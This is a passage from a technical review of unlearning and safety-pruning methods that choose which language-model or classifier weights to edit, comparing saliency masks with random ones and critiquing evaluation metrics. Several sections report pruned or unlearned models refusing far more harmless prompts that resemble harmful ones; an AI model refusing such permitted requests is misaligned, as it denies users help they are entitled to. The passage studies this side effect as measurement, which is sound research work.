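Ranking all the weights together means the scores determine how much of each layer is edited, but this requires scores that are comparable between layers. Gradients depend on each layer's scale. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the gradients in the first layer and doubles them in the second. SalUn's mask would then include more weights from the second layer and fewer from the first, whereas gradient-times-weight scores would stay the same. Ranking within each layer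 avoids the problem but edits the same fraction of every layer, even if the behaviour depends mainly on a few.

Some types of weight matrix may also be better targets than others. Sondej and colleagues got the best results from editing the first matrix of each MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They suggest this is because changing it can switch off the MLP's neurons. Editing the second matrix harmed general performance more.

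### Single weights or whole neurons

An editor can also score and change whole neurons, each of which has many incoming and outgoing weights. In their Python experiment, Sondej and colleagues compared deleting neurons that were active on the forget set but not on the retain set with deleting individual weights that had strong signals on both sides. Deleting weights was "dramatically better", although both methods did worse than gradient-based unlearning. The two methods also used different scores, which may explain part of the gap.

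Sondej and Yang (2025) later found, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, that masking individual weights could be too fine-grained. On one token, the gradient for a weight is its input value multiplied by the gradient at its output. If an input carries general information, an update can therefore do harm through every weight attached to that input.

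One experiment compared masking individual weights with masking whole rows and columns of a weight matrix while making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. It used a fact about Italy to decide which updates to block, then measured the damage to a fact about Spain. With individual weights masked, the damage was 33% as large as the useful forgetting, which was measured on a paraphrase of the French fact. Masking whole rows and columns reduced this to 5%. The comparison covers only part of one matrix, but it shows how masking individual weights can miss harmful updates when the damage shifts between weights that share an input or output.

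Even a neuron may be the wrong unit to edit, because it can help represent several concepts. Sondej and Yang got better results by removing common patterns of activity that involve many neurons. In image generators, *Forget-It-All* (2026) found that combining channel-wise and layer-wise pruning worked best. The best unit therefore seems to depend on the model and the edit.

### A complete example: Pruning Unsafe Tickets

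*Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, by Si and colleagues, combines most of these choices in an edit that only deletes weights. The "tickets" are parts of the network that they think produce unsafe answers. They edited Mistral-7B as follows:

1. Ask the model a set of unsafe prompts and let a safety classifier label its answers. Group similar answers and pick 32 representative safe answers and 32 unsafe ones, each limited to 50 tokens.
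2. Compute Wanda scores on the tokens of the answers, leaving out the prompts.
3. Divide each weight's score on the unsafe answers by its score on the safe ones, and standardise the ratios within each component (one weight matrix).
4. Find the component whose top 10% of weights have the highest total score, and set those weights to zero.
5. Repeat until the edit has removed at least 3% of the weights, then choose the best version along the way using separate test data.

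Using the model's own answers ensures that the scores reflect failures it actually makes. The last two steps can be done greedily, by always pruning the highest-scoring component, or with a beam search, which tries several components and keeps the five best models at each round. The search is meant to favour models that get worse at predicting unsafe answers but not safe ones, although the printed formula has the sign reversed.

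The ratio largely cancels each weight's size, so it ranks input channels by how much more active they are during unsafe answers. All the weights attached to one input have almost the same score, so deleting the top 10% of weights comes close to disconnecting 10% of the inputs, which is closer to pruning whole neurons than individual weights. As printed, the Wanda formula would give every weight in a component nearly the same ratio, but the code presumably measures each input separately, as Wanda does.

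All the deletions were in the second MLP matrix and the attention layer's output matrix. Disconnecting an input to the second MLP matrix silences a neuron. Sondej and colleagues also attribute their success with the first MLP matrix to silencing neurons, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

| Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Utility (out of 10) |
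| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before pruning | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| 3% in one pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Greedy | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

The greedy version took under 8 minutes and the beam search took 41, with little difference in the results. The amount removed from a component each round affected the results more. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% when each round removed 1% of a component, 1.67% at 10%, and 5% at 20%.

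The beam search differs from the one-pass version in searching for components, and it may also have removed fewer weights. It made 27 cuts, which total only about 1.1% of Mistral-7B's weights if each removed 10% of a matrix. In that case, either the chosen model came from before the search reached the 3% limit, or the limit counts only some of the weights.

The pruned model also refused twice as many harmless prompts chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. One likely reason is that both sets of answers came from unsafe prompts, so many of the safe answers were probably refusals. Pruning by a ratio computed on these answers would tend to delete weights that are active when the model complies and keep those active when it refuses. Adding ordinary helpful answers to the safe set might reduce this side effect.

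Refusals didn't increase in every model. In a version of Llama-3 that had lost much of its safety training, pruning lowered unsafe answers from 20.2% to 3.67% and refusals of harmless prompts from 43.0% to 24.3%, while utility fell from 8.61 to 7.13. Si and colleagues don't report running the same search with randomly chosen inputs disconnected. The search measures the loss on safe and unsafe answers at every round, so it could find a good edit even if the ratio were a poor way to choose inputs.

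## Measuring the damage to other capabilities

Removing a model's knowledge of hazardous biology can also weaken its knowledge of ordinary biology or make its writing repetitive. No single test detects every kind of damage, and the amount of damage depends on how strongly the editor applies the unlearning. A mask that seems to do little harm may have hardly changed the model, or the tests may have missed the damage.

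### What to test

MMLU is the usual test of general knowledge, but its average can hide a large loss in one area. If an edit lowered accuracy on one of the 57 subjects from 60% to chance and left the others alone, the average would fall by only about 0.6 points. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports MMLU for comparison with older papers but doesn't recommend it as a measure of utility. Raw scores also understate losses, because guessing scores 25%. When Jia and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge without a mask, MMLU fell from 58.2% to 44.6%. The raw score fell by 23%, but the score above chance, which is the part that *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts, fell by 41%.

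Knowledge close to the removed topic needs its own test because it tends to be damaged most. One part of *MUSE* (2024) uses the Harry Potter books as the forget set and wiki articles about the series as the retain set. A model should lose the text of the novels but still be able to identify the characters. *Unlearning That Lasts* words each question about related topics in several ways and averages the results, so that a model can't do well by remembering only one format.

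Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick check of fluency. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) treats a retain-set perplexity above 10 as a sign of collapse, whereas *ShadowBench* (2026) disqualifies models only above 100. The choice of limit can change which method wins. In one experiment with GPT-2 Medium, the method that leaked least had a perplexity of 79, which would fail the first limit but pass the second. Perplexity also depends on the text and the model, so comparing the edited model's perplexity with the original model's is safer than using a fixed limit.

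Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good answers. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also measures repetition and has another language model compare unlabeled answers from the edited and original models. A win rate near 0.5 for the edited model means the edit preserved answer quality, and a much lower rate means the edit reduced it.

Measuring unnecessary refusals requires a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A set like this revealed that refusals rose after Si and colleagues pruned Mistral-7B. Multiple-choice tests can miss this increase because they often compare the probabilities of the listed answers without asking the model to write anything.

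### Comparing edits at equal retention

In most unlearning runs, the model forgets more and loses more of its other capabilities as training continues, so the results depend on when the researcher stops. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) trained a Llama-2 model to forget two of TOFU's invented authors. The model's score on retained answers was 0.826 before unlearning, 0.820 at the checkpoint the researchers selected and 0.779 at the end of training. At the selected checkpoint, the model already gave no correct answers to the original questions about the forgotten authors, so training after that point brought little benefit and lowered the retained score about seven times as much as the training before it.

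Lee and colleagues compare methods over a range of stopping points. Saving many checkpoints of a large model is expensive, so they mix the original weights $\theta_o$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

They raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and test each mixture. Frozen weights are the same in both models, so they stay unchanged in every mixture, as the mask requires. Mixing gives every method a comparable range of strengths, though a mixture isn't the same model that stopping earlier would have produced.

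The first of their two measures, MU95, is the forget quality when the model's utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Suppose utility starts at 0.60, so the target is 0.57. If one mixture has a utility of 0.58 and a forget quality of −16, and the next has 0.56 and −14, interpolation gives an MU95 of −15. A higher MU95 is better, since the best possible forget quality is 0.

The utility score inside MU95 can rise even when no answer has improved. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that TOFU calculates utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores, using three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions. A harmonic mean depends heavily on its lowest value. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the result is 0.45, and raising the lowest score to 0.2 lifts it to 0.60. Unlearning can raise a low probability score by accident. *TULIP* (2026) cites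 a Llama-3.1-8B model whose utility rose from 0.627 to 0.690 after unlearning, and replaces the harmonic mean with a plain average of how well the written answers match the correct ones.

The second measure, AUES, is the area under a curve that plots retention against forgetting:

$$\text{AUES} = \int RS \; d(FS), \qquad FS = 1 - ES_{\text{forget}}, \quad RS = ES_{\text{retain}}$$

ES is extraction strength, the measure of word-for-word recall used in the PerTA experiments. A larger AUES, the area under the ES curve, means that the model kept more of the retain set as it lost the forget set. AUES doesn't depend on one stopping point, but it includes models too damaged to deploy, and it measures only memory of retain answers, which is one kind of ability. AUES is also hard to compare between models, because its largest possible value depends on how much the original model had memorised.

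*Forget What Comes Next* uses a similar area but rescales both axes. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for a retrained model or a set target. Utility is measured as a fraction of the original model's utility. An area of 1 means the method reached full forgetting without losing any utility.

### WAGLE's comparison of masks

Jia and colleagues provide the main side-by-side record of magnitude, Wanda, random and WAGLE masks in language models. They call the magnitude and Wanda versions "pruned", which could suggest that they deleted the unselected weights. Their formula instead uses

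$$m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_o$$

so unselected weights stay frozen at their original values. The experiments therefore compare choices of weights to fine-tune, not choices of weights to delete.

The researchers combined the masks with three forget losses. Gradient difference uses gradient ascent on the forget set, NPO trains the model to avoid its original answers, and PO trains it to give replies such as "I have no knowledge on that subject". They used all three alongside ordinary training on the retain set. They also included LoRA, a common type of adapter, in the comparison.

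The first experiment removed 10% of TOFU from LLaMA2-7B-chat. The forgetting score averages four measures, including accuracy on the forgotten questions and a test for signs that the model was trained on the text. The utility score averages accuracy and word overlap on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Before unlearning, the forgetting score was 0.245 and the utility score was 0.904.

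| Weights trained | Gradient difference: forgetting | Utility | NPO: forgetting | Utility | PO: forgetting | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.958 | 0.562 | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Random mask | 0.495 | 0.809 | 0.955 | 0.423 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| Magnitude mask | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.267 | 0.896 | 0.588 | 0.473 |
| Wanda mask | 0.275 | 0.882 | 0.329 | 0.863 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
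| LoRA adapter | 0.317 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.867 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.535 | 0.813 | 0.960 | 0.619 | 0.742 | 0.894 |

With gradient difference, the magnitude mask kept almost all of the model's utility because the model had barely changed. Forgetting rose only from 0.245 to 0.249.

With PO, the same kind of mask did the most damage. Accuracy on the remaining invented authors fell from 0.86 to 0.27, while accuracy on world facts fell only from 0.86 to 0.67, so testing world facts alone would have missed most of the damage. PO trains the model to claim ignorance, and the model probably learned to do so even for authors it was meant to remember.

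The magnitude mask blocked forgetting when the random mask didn't, which is odd because a magnitude mask as large as WAGLE's would freeze only the smallest 5% to 20% of the weights. Rounding could be part of the explanation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012, so a step of 0.00001 has no effect. Such a step can change only very small weights, which are the ones a magnitude mask freezes. The researchers tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and AdamW, their training algorithm, usually takes steps about as large as the learning rate. If their code stored the weights in bfloat16, the result may have little to do with where the model keeps its knowledge. But the PO run changed the model a lot, so rounding could explain all the results only if that run used a higher learning rate.

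WAGLE's clearest advantage on TOFU came with NPO, where it led to about as much forgetting as the random mask and kept 0.20 more utility. But the random mask also did much worse than training every weight, which is surprising because it probably froze only a small share of the weights. Tuning differences or chance may have affected the result. When Lee and colleagues reran this comparison using MU95 and AUES, WAGLE did no better than random masks. LoRA, which doesn't select individual weights, kept more utility than WAGLE but led to slightly less forgetting.

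The NPO models also show why fluency needs a separate test. Jia and colleagues define forget quality as 1 minus the p-value of a test that compares the model's behaviour on the forget and retain sets. Any difference between the two raises this score, whereas TOFU's version tests for similarity to a model that never saw the forget set. NPO scored the maximum of 1.000 both with WAGLE and without a mask. In a published example, both versions answered a question about a forgotten author with unreadable characters, but a model that had never seen the author would probably have written a fluent guess.

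The second experiment removed hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from Zephyr-7B. In the table, the hazard score is the average accuracy on the two subjects, and the cost is the number of MMLU points lost for each point of hazard accuracy removed.

| Weights trained | Gradient difference: hazard (%) | MMLU (%) | Cost | NPO: hazard (%) | MMLU (%) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
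| None (original model) | 54.0 | 58.2 | – | 54.0 | 58.2 | – |
| All | 34.4 | 44.6 | 0.69 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 0.91 |
| Magnitude mask | 49.7 | 54.8 | 0.78 | 39.8 | 49.5 | 0.62 |
| Wanda mask | 46.9 | 50.9 | 1.03 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 0.57 |
| LoRA adapter | 32.2 | 43.5 | 0.67 | 46.4 | 52.5 | 0.75 |
| WAGLE mask | 31.3 | 55.3 | 0.13 | 29.7 | 50.3 | 0.32 |

With gradient difference, the magnitude and WAGLE masks looked equally good on MMLU, but the magnitude mask left hazard accuracy at 50%, while WAGLE lowered it to 31%. Their forgetting scores (1 minus hazard accuracy) were therefore 0.50 and 0.69. Per point of forgetting, the model lost slightly more general knowledge with the magnitude mask than with no mask.

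The cost column is only a rough guide, because damage often grows faster than forgetting. A light edit should therefore have a lower value than a heavy one, which makes the magnitude mask's result with gradient difference look worse. With NPO, the magnitude and Wanda masks had lower values than training all the weights, but they also caused less forgetting, so the difference may not come from the choice of weights. WAGLE's advantage is more convincing because it caused the most forgetting with both losses.

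The unmasked NPO run also gave the retain loss four times as much influence as the other runs did. This should have helped it keep general knowledge, yet its MMLU score was the lowest in the table.

This experiment didn't test a random mask, but freezing weights at random didn't help on TOFU, so freezing alone is less likely to explain WAGLE's large gain here. A contrast between the forget and retain sets doesn't explain the gain either, because at this setting the score favours weights that matter to both.

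Another explanation may be that AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a tiny, noisy gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient. At this setting, WAGLE mostly freezes weights whose gradient is near zero on at least one set. Some of these weights would have moved a long way without contributing much to forgetting, so freezing them could reduce the damage.

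In the last two experiments, Jia and colleagues used PO to remove Harry Potter text and toxic replies from LLaMA2-7B models, with web text as the retain set. WAGLE again made the models forget more than training every weight did, but their average score on eight general tests was slightly lower.

| Weights trained | Overlap with Harry Potter text | General accuracy (%) | Toxicity score | General accuracy (%) |
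| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.165 | 61.3 | 0.103 | 62.1 |
| All | 0.074 | 60.9 | 0.092 | 62.3 |
| Wanda mask | 0.063 | 59.1 | 0.077 | 61.8 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.084 | 61.1 | 0.092 | 61.9 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.043 | 60.5 | 0.067 | 61.3 |

WAGLE may have offered a better trade-off here, or it may just have pushed the model further along the same trade-off. Telling these apart would require testing each mask at several stopping points. Neither experiment included a random or magnitude mask.

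### How much the model itself matters

The same edit can do very different amounts of damage to different models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* measured this with six language models of 254 million weights each, all trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the training text. The paper also tested the models on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are related topics that the unlearning methods never trained on.

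To make the models differ, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. In some training steps, biology articles updated only these reserved parts. A tenth of the other articles trained the rest of the model with the reserved parts switched off, and the remaining articles trained the whole model normally. They trained one model without this procedure and the others with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

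The procedure worked as intended. The more it was applied to a model, the more the model's internal activity on biology text differed from its activity on unrelated text. The largest increase came between the 40% and 60% models. The difference between related and unrelated topics also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods without using any information about how the models had been trained. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on biology text in random directions. For each method and model, the researchers ran four to six settings with five random seeds and compared the damage when the forget loss had risen by 0.4.

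| Method | Retain damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated | Damage to related topics, on the same comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear difference |

RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to the retain set as WDR, so a fourfold reduction matters much less in absolute terms for RMU.

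The researchers acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. Even so, the experiment shows that damage can vary fourfold when the data and the unlearning method stay the same. A mask tested on one model could do much more harm on another, so masks should be compared on the same model. These models were also small and trained in an unusual way, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to larger models.

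The study also sensibly stopped each run once the forget loss went slightly above that of a model trained without biology. Beyond that point, a higher loss is more likely to mean a broken model than better forgetting.

### Freezing the useful weights

*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts by finding weights to protect, whereas most safety masks are built by first finding weights to change. Its method, CKU, computes SNIP scores on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and freezes the highest-scoring 80% of the weights in selected MLP layers. The paper calls the scored units "neurons", but the formula scores individual weights. CKU then uses gradient ascent on harmful answers to 520 requests, with no training on retain data.

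On Llama-2-7B-Chat, average accuracy on five general tests barely changed, from 57.54% to 57.51%, and a score for multi-turn conversation fell from 6.35 to 6.26 out of 10. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 11.5% to 4.2%, and that of another fell from 20.8% to 6.5%. Without a system prompt, a third attack, which varies how words are sampled from the model, still worked 71% of the time, down from 92%.

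Some of the protection probably comes from stopping early. CKU stops raising the loss on harmful answers once it reaches a limit, which Li, Shi and colleagues set at 1.5. Limits below 1 had no effect, presumably because the loss started at about 1. If so, the edit raised it by only about 0.5. Higher limits made the model safer but less accurate.

They also repeated the edit with randomly chosen frozen weights:

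| Frozen weights | Successful attacks (%) | General accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest SNIP scores | 1.20 | 57.85 |
| Random | 2.16 | 57.42 |

The paper describes the random version as causing considerable damage, but its accuracy was only 0.12 points below the original model's. The SNIP version's accuracy is also 0.34 points higher here than in the main results, so a gap of 0.43 points could be mostly noise. The attack percentages fit a test of 417 prompts, which would mean 5 successful attacks compared with 9. The experiment better supports making a small, restricted edit than using SNIP to choose the weights.

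CKU's tests could also miss excessive refusals. The attack test counts an answer as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The five general tests use fixed answer choices, and the researchers didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The conversation score might reveal widespread refusals, but not ones limited to sensitive subjects.

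### Mask or retain data?

Every masked run by Jia and colleagues also trained on retain data, so the abilities that survived can't be attributed to the mask alone. On TOFU with PO, utility was 0.904 before unlearning, 0.889 after training all the weights, and 0.894 with WAGLE. Retain data seems to have preserved most of the utility there, perhaps because the retain set contained the same kind of questions as the utility test.

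The mask seemed to matter more for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Gradient difference without a mask lost 13.6 points on MMLU despite the retain training, while WAGLE lost 2.9. The retain set was unrelated text that covered little of what MMLU tests, so a mask may help most with abilities that the retain data leaves out. This is only one possible reading, because the two experiments also used different models and forget sets.

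*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that the choice of forget and retain examples can itself improve the trade-off between forgetting and retention. A fair test of masks should therefore keep both sets fixed.

CKU shows that an edit can do little measured damage without any retain training, but its edit was small and the random version did almost as well. To measure how much the mask and retain training each protect other capabilities, a researcher could run the same edit with both, with each alone, and with neither, and compare the four versions at the same level of forgetting. The comparison should also include the compute used for the scores, since computing SNIP scores on Alpaca takes a forward and a backward pass over the data, about as much compute as training on it once.

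## Comparing the selected weights with random ones

To test whether the saliency scores help, a researcher can repeat the edit with a random mask. Both runs start from the same model and use the same losses, data, number of steps and share of weights selected, so they differ only in which weights may change. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) uses random masks as a baseline for ordinary fine-tuning because these masks require very few assumptions about the network.

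Papers on unlearning often make only part of this comparison. Fan and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random one for image generation, but they showed sample pictures and gave no scores. For image classifiers, they compared SalUn's mask only with using no mask.

### Making the comparison fair

Like the shuffled masks in pruning, the random mask should take the same number of weights from each layer as the scored one, because layer counts alone can affect results considerably. *GEM* (2025) fine-tuned language models by training only 0.1% of their weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, one model scored 85.3% when every layer had the same number of trainable weights and 89.5% when the method chose the number for each layer. The method also beat random masks, but those masks used equal numbers in every layer, so part of the gain may come from the layer counts.

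The code also has to keep the unselected weights fixed. Momentum carries part of each training step into the next, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly, so either can change a weight even when the mask has set its gradient to zero. Habbati and colleagues held the frozen weights at their original values and cleared their momentum at every step.

Even after the same number of steps, the model may forget more with one mask than with the other. In one small step of gradient ascent, the forget loss rises in proportion to the sum of the selected weights' squared slopes. If the slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the half of the weights with the steepest slopes accounts for 93% of the sum over all weights, and a random half accounts for about 50%. The model would then forget almost twice as fast at first with the scored mask, and it might suffer more damage for the same reason,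 so it is better to compare the masks at the same level of forgetting.

### Testing whether two masks are equally good

Suppose a scored mask beats a random one by 2 points, but the difference is not statistically significant. The masks may be equally good, or the experiment may be too small or noisy to detect a real difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

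An equivalence test instead asks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, such as 5 percentage points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be as low as −δ, and the other whether it could be as high as +δ. If the data reject both possibilities, the masks are equivalent within the margin. For $n$ pairs of runs whose differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistics are

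$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten pairs and an error rate of 5%, $t_L$ must be above 1.83 and $t_U$ below −1.83. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin.

Habbati and colleagues used this test with a margin of 5 points to compare SalUn's mask with a random one in image classifiers. They measured how much of a forgotten class someone could still recognise from the model's internal activity. Each pair of results came from one forgotten class, averaged over three random seeds. The intervals below follow from their published results for each class. A negative difference means less of the class remained recoverable with SalUn's mask.

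| Dataset | Average difference (points) | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 to 0.5 | Equivalent |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.2 | 8.1 | −5.8 to 3.5 | Inconclusive |

On CIFAR-10, the masks would have passed even with a margin of 2 points. The average difference on CIFAR-100 is also small, but results varied so much between classes that SalUn's mask could still be more than 5 points better.

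Testing more classes would improve the chance of establishing equivalence. By Lakens's approximation, an experiment needs about $8.6\,(s/\delta)^2$ pairs for that chance to be 80% when there is truly no difference. For the CIFAR-100 comparison, that is about 22 classes. Habbati and colleagues estimate about 40, using a larger standard deviation of 13 points.

The choice of margin also needs a justification. Tomek and colleagues recommend basing it on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Habbati and colleagues set theirs close to the variation between random seeds, which was 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10, and argue that an attacker wouldn't care about anything smaller. For hazardous knowledge, a developer might choose the smallest rise in the hazard score that would change a decision to release the model.

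### One edit with several masks

Habbati and colleagues edited ResNet-18 classifiers to remove one class at a time, for all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten classes of CIFAR-100. They used SalUn's training on wrong labels with SalUn's mask, a random mask, no mask, and a mask of the weights with the highest Fisher scores. Each mask selected half of the weights. Afterwards, none of the models gave the forgotten images their original label.

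To check what remained inside the model, they averaged its internal features over five images of the forgotten class. The recovery rate in the table is the share of other images from that class whose features were closer to this average than to the average for any other class.

| Model | Recovery, CIFAR-10 (%) | Recovery, CIFAR-100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| SalUn mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
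| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Early layers only | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

The first four edits gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10, and all left far more recoverable than retraining did. The second test was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal features with the true labels. SalUn, random and no mask were equivalent on both datasets, differing by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues also tried selecting 10%, 30% and 70% of the weights on three classes, and SalUn's mask had no consistent advantage at any of these percentages.

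The Fisher mask adds little independent evidence because it contains nearly the same weights as the SalUn mask. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The index was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so the masks shared about 91% and 97% of their weights.

Another experiment froze the last of the network's four main blocks and the final classifier, so that only the earlier layers, with 24.8% of the weights, could change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%, though this took more training. The linear probe gave about the same result as with SalUn.

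On CIFAR-100, however, recovery was 59.0% after the early edit and 25.5% with SalUn's mask, and tripling the learning rate didn't close the gap. The choice of layers can therefore affect what remains inside the model even when the choice of weights within those layers makes no visible difference. Habbati and colleagues don't regard the 25.5% result as true erasure, because the linear probe could still identify the class 92.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% after retraining.

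### Problems with the explanation

Habbati and colleagues attribute the similar results to the location of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forgotten class was in the last two blocks and the final classifier, so most of the update fell there under every mask. But going by their figures, these layers also contain about 94% of the network's weights, so the gradient is no more concentrated there than the weights are. SalUn's mask selected 48% of the weights in the last block and 67% in the first, so large gradients were more common early in the network. The random mask had almost the same share of its weights in the late layers as SalUn's did, because most of the network's weights are there.

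They also argue that the masks are not specific to the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask for one class had a Jaccard index of 0.397 with masks for other classes and 0.395 with masks computed from the retain set. They call the masks for different classes highly overlapping, but an index of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, and unrelated masks that each select half the weights would share 50% by chance (an index of 0.333). Masks computed from the same images with scrambled labels scored 0.674, so the selection depends on the images. SalUn seems to pick fairly different weights for each class, but the choice made no difference to recovery on CIFAR-10.

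The masks may look equivalent partly because the edit hardly changed what the tests measured, except for recovery on CIFAR-100. Recovery on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% before unlearning and about 93% afterwards with every mask. The linear probe's results barely changed either. Recovery on CIFAR-100 fell a lot, but the comparison there between SalUn's mask and the random one was inconclusive.

The wrong labels may have contributed to this. According to the paper, the edit draws them at random, but the edited models gave most of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images the next label in the dataset's standard list. They labeled airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and so on, with trucks, the last class, labeled as airplanes. In each class, 65% to 96% of the images got the next label. The paper attributes the pattern to the geometry of the model's features, but the code more likely assigned the next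 label to every image. A model can learn such a change while still representing images of the same class similarly, and the forgotten images did stay in a tight cluster. Random labels might break up the cluster more and give the choice of weights more influence.

These problems limit how far the result extends, but they don't provide evidence that SalUn's scores helped.

### Evidence that selection helps

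*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh et al., 2024) reports a clear advantage over random selection for its method, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), which builds on research into where networks memorise individual examples. DEL computes gradient-times-weight scores on the forget set and averages them over each channel, a group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs. It then resets the highest-scoring channels and retrains them on the retain set.

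DEL's selection beat SalUn's on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-100. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also compared both selections with random masks that took the same number of weights from each layer, with 16% of the weights selected overall. The table shows how much more accurate the edited model was on the forget set than a model retrained without that data, so a gap of zero would match retraining.

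| Selection method | Gap with scored weights (points) | Gap with random weights (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEL | 2.86 | 8.58 |
| SalUn | 8.26 | 13.26 |

Both scored selections beat their random controls by at least 5 points. DEL's scored selection beat SalUn's by 5.4 points, but DEL's random control also beat SalUn's random control by 4.7 points. If the edits were otherwise the same, most of DEL's lead probably came from how many weights it took from each layer, not from better choices within layers.

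Accuracy on new images was slightly lower with DEL's selection than with the random mask, at 2.62 points below the retrained model's compared with 1.89. A general loss of 0.7 points could explain only a small part of the extra forgetting. In the version published in 2025, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues describe the result as a better trade-off between unlearning and accuracy.

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, tested another edit that resets weights. They studied federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their data, and tried to remove the contribution of one party out of five. Their score is the square of a ratio:

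$$s_i = \left(\frac{h_{f,i}}{h_{D,i}}\right)^2$$

Here $h_{f,i}$ is the second derivative of the loss on the data to forget, and $h_{D,i}$ is the same derivative on all the training data. The edit resets the highest-scoring weights in each layer to their values before training, then briefly retrains the model on the remaining data. The control resets the same number of randomly chosen weights in each layer.

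The scored weights gave a consistently better trade-off between forgetting and accuracy than the random ones when each party had one class that no other party had, and when the parties had different but overlapping mixtures of classes. When each party's data was a random sample, the two selections performed about equally. As with selective synaptic dampening, there is little for the ratio to measure when the forget set is random, so the ranking is mostly noise.

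Balordi and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test on the random samples. Accuracy after the edit had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points across 20 runs, so they could have missed a small advantage. The edit also did a lot of damage even where the scores helped. On CIFAR-10 with one distinctive class per party, it reset 4.3% of the weights and left accuracy on new images at 60.2%, compared with 73.2% for a retrained model.

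### Why the results differ

The size of the selected units can't fully explain the disagreement. DEL selects channels, but SalUn's scores, which select individual weights, also beat random selection in Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' test. The kind of forget set doesn't fully explain it either. Using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Balordi and colleagues found that scores helped remove data that included a distinctive class, while Habbati and colleagues found no benefit when removing whole classes.

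The kind of edit is a more likely reason. Training on wrong labels pushes the model to forget through whichever weights are free to change, and in the early-layer experiment even a quarter of the network was enough. The retraining after a reset uses only retained data, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for remembering. Forgetting then depends mainly on what the reset destroyed, so the choice of weights matters more. NLSR's edit, which restores weights from a safer model, has no forget loss either, and random selection did clearly worse there too.

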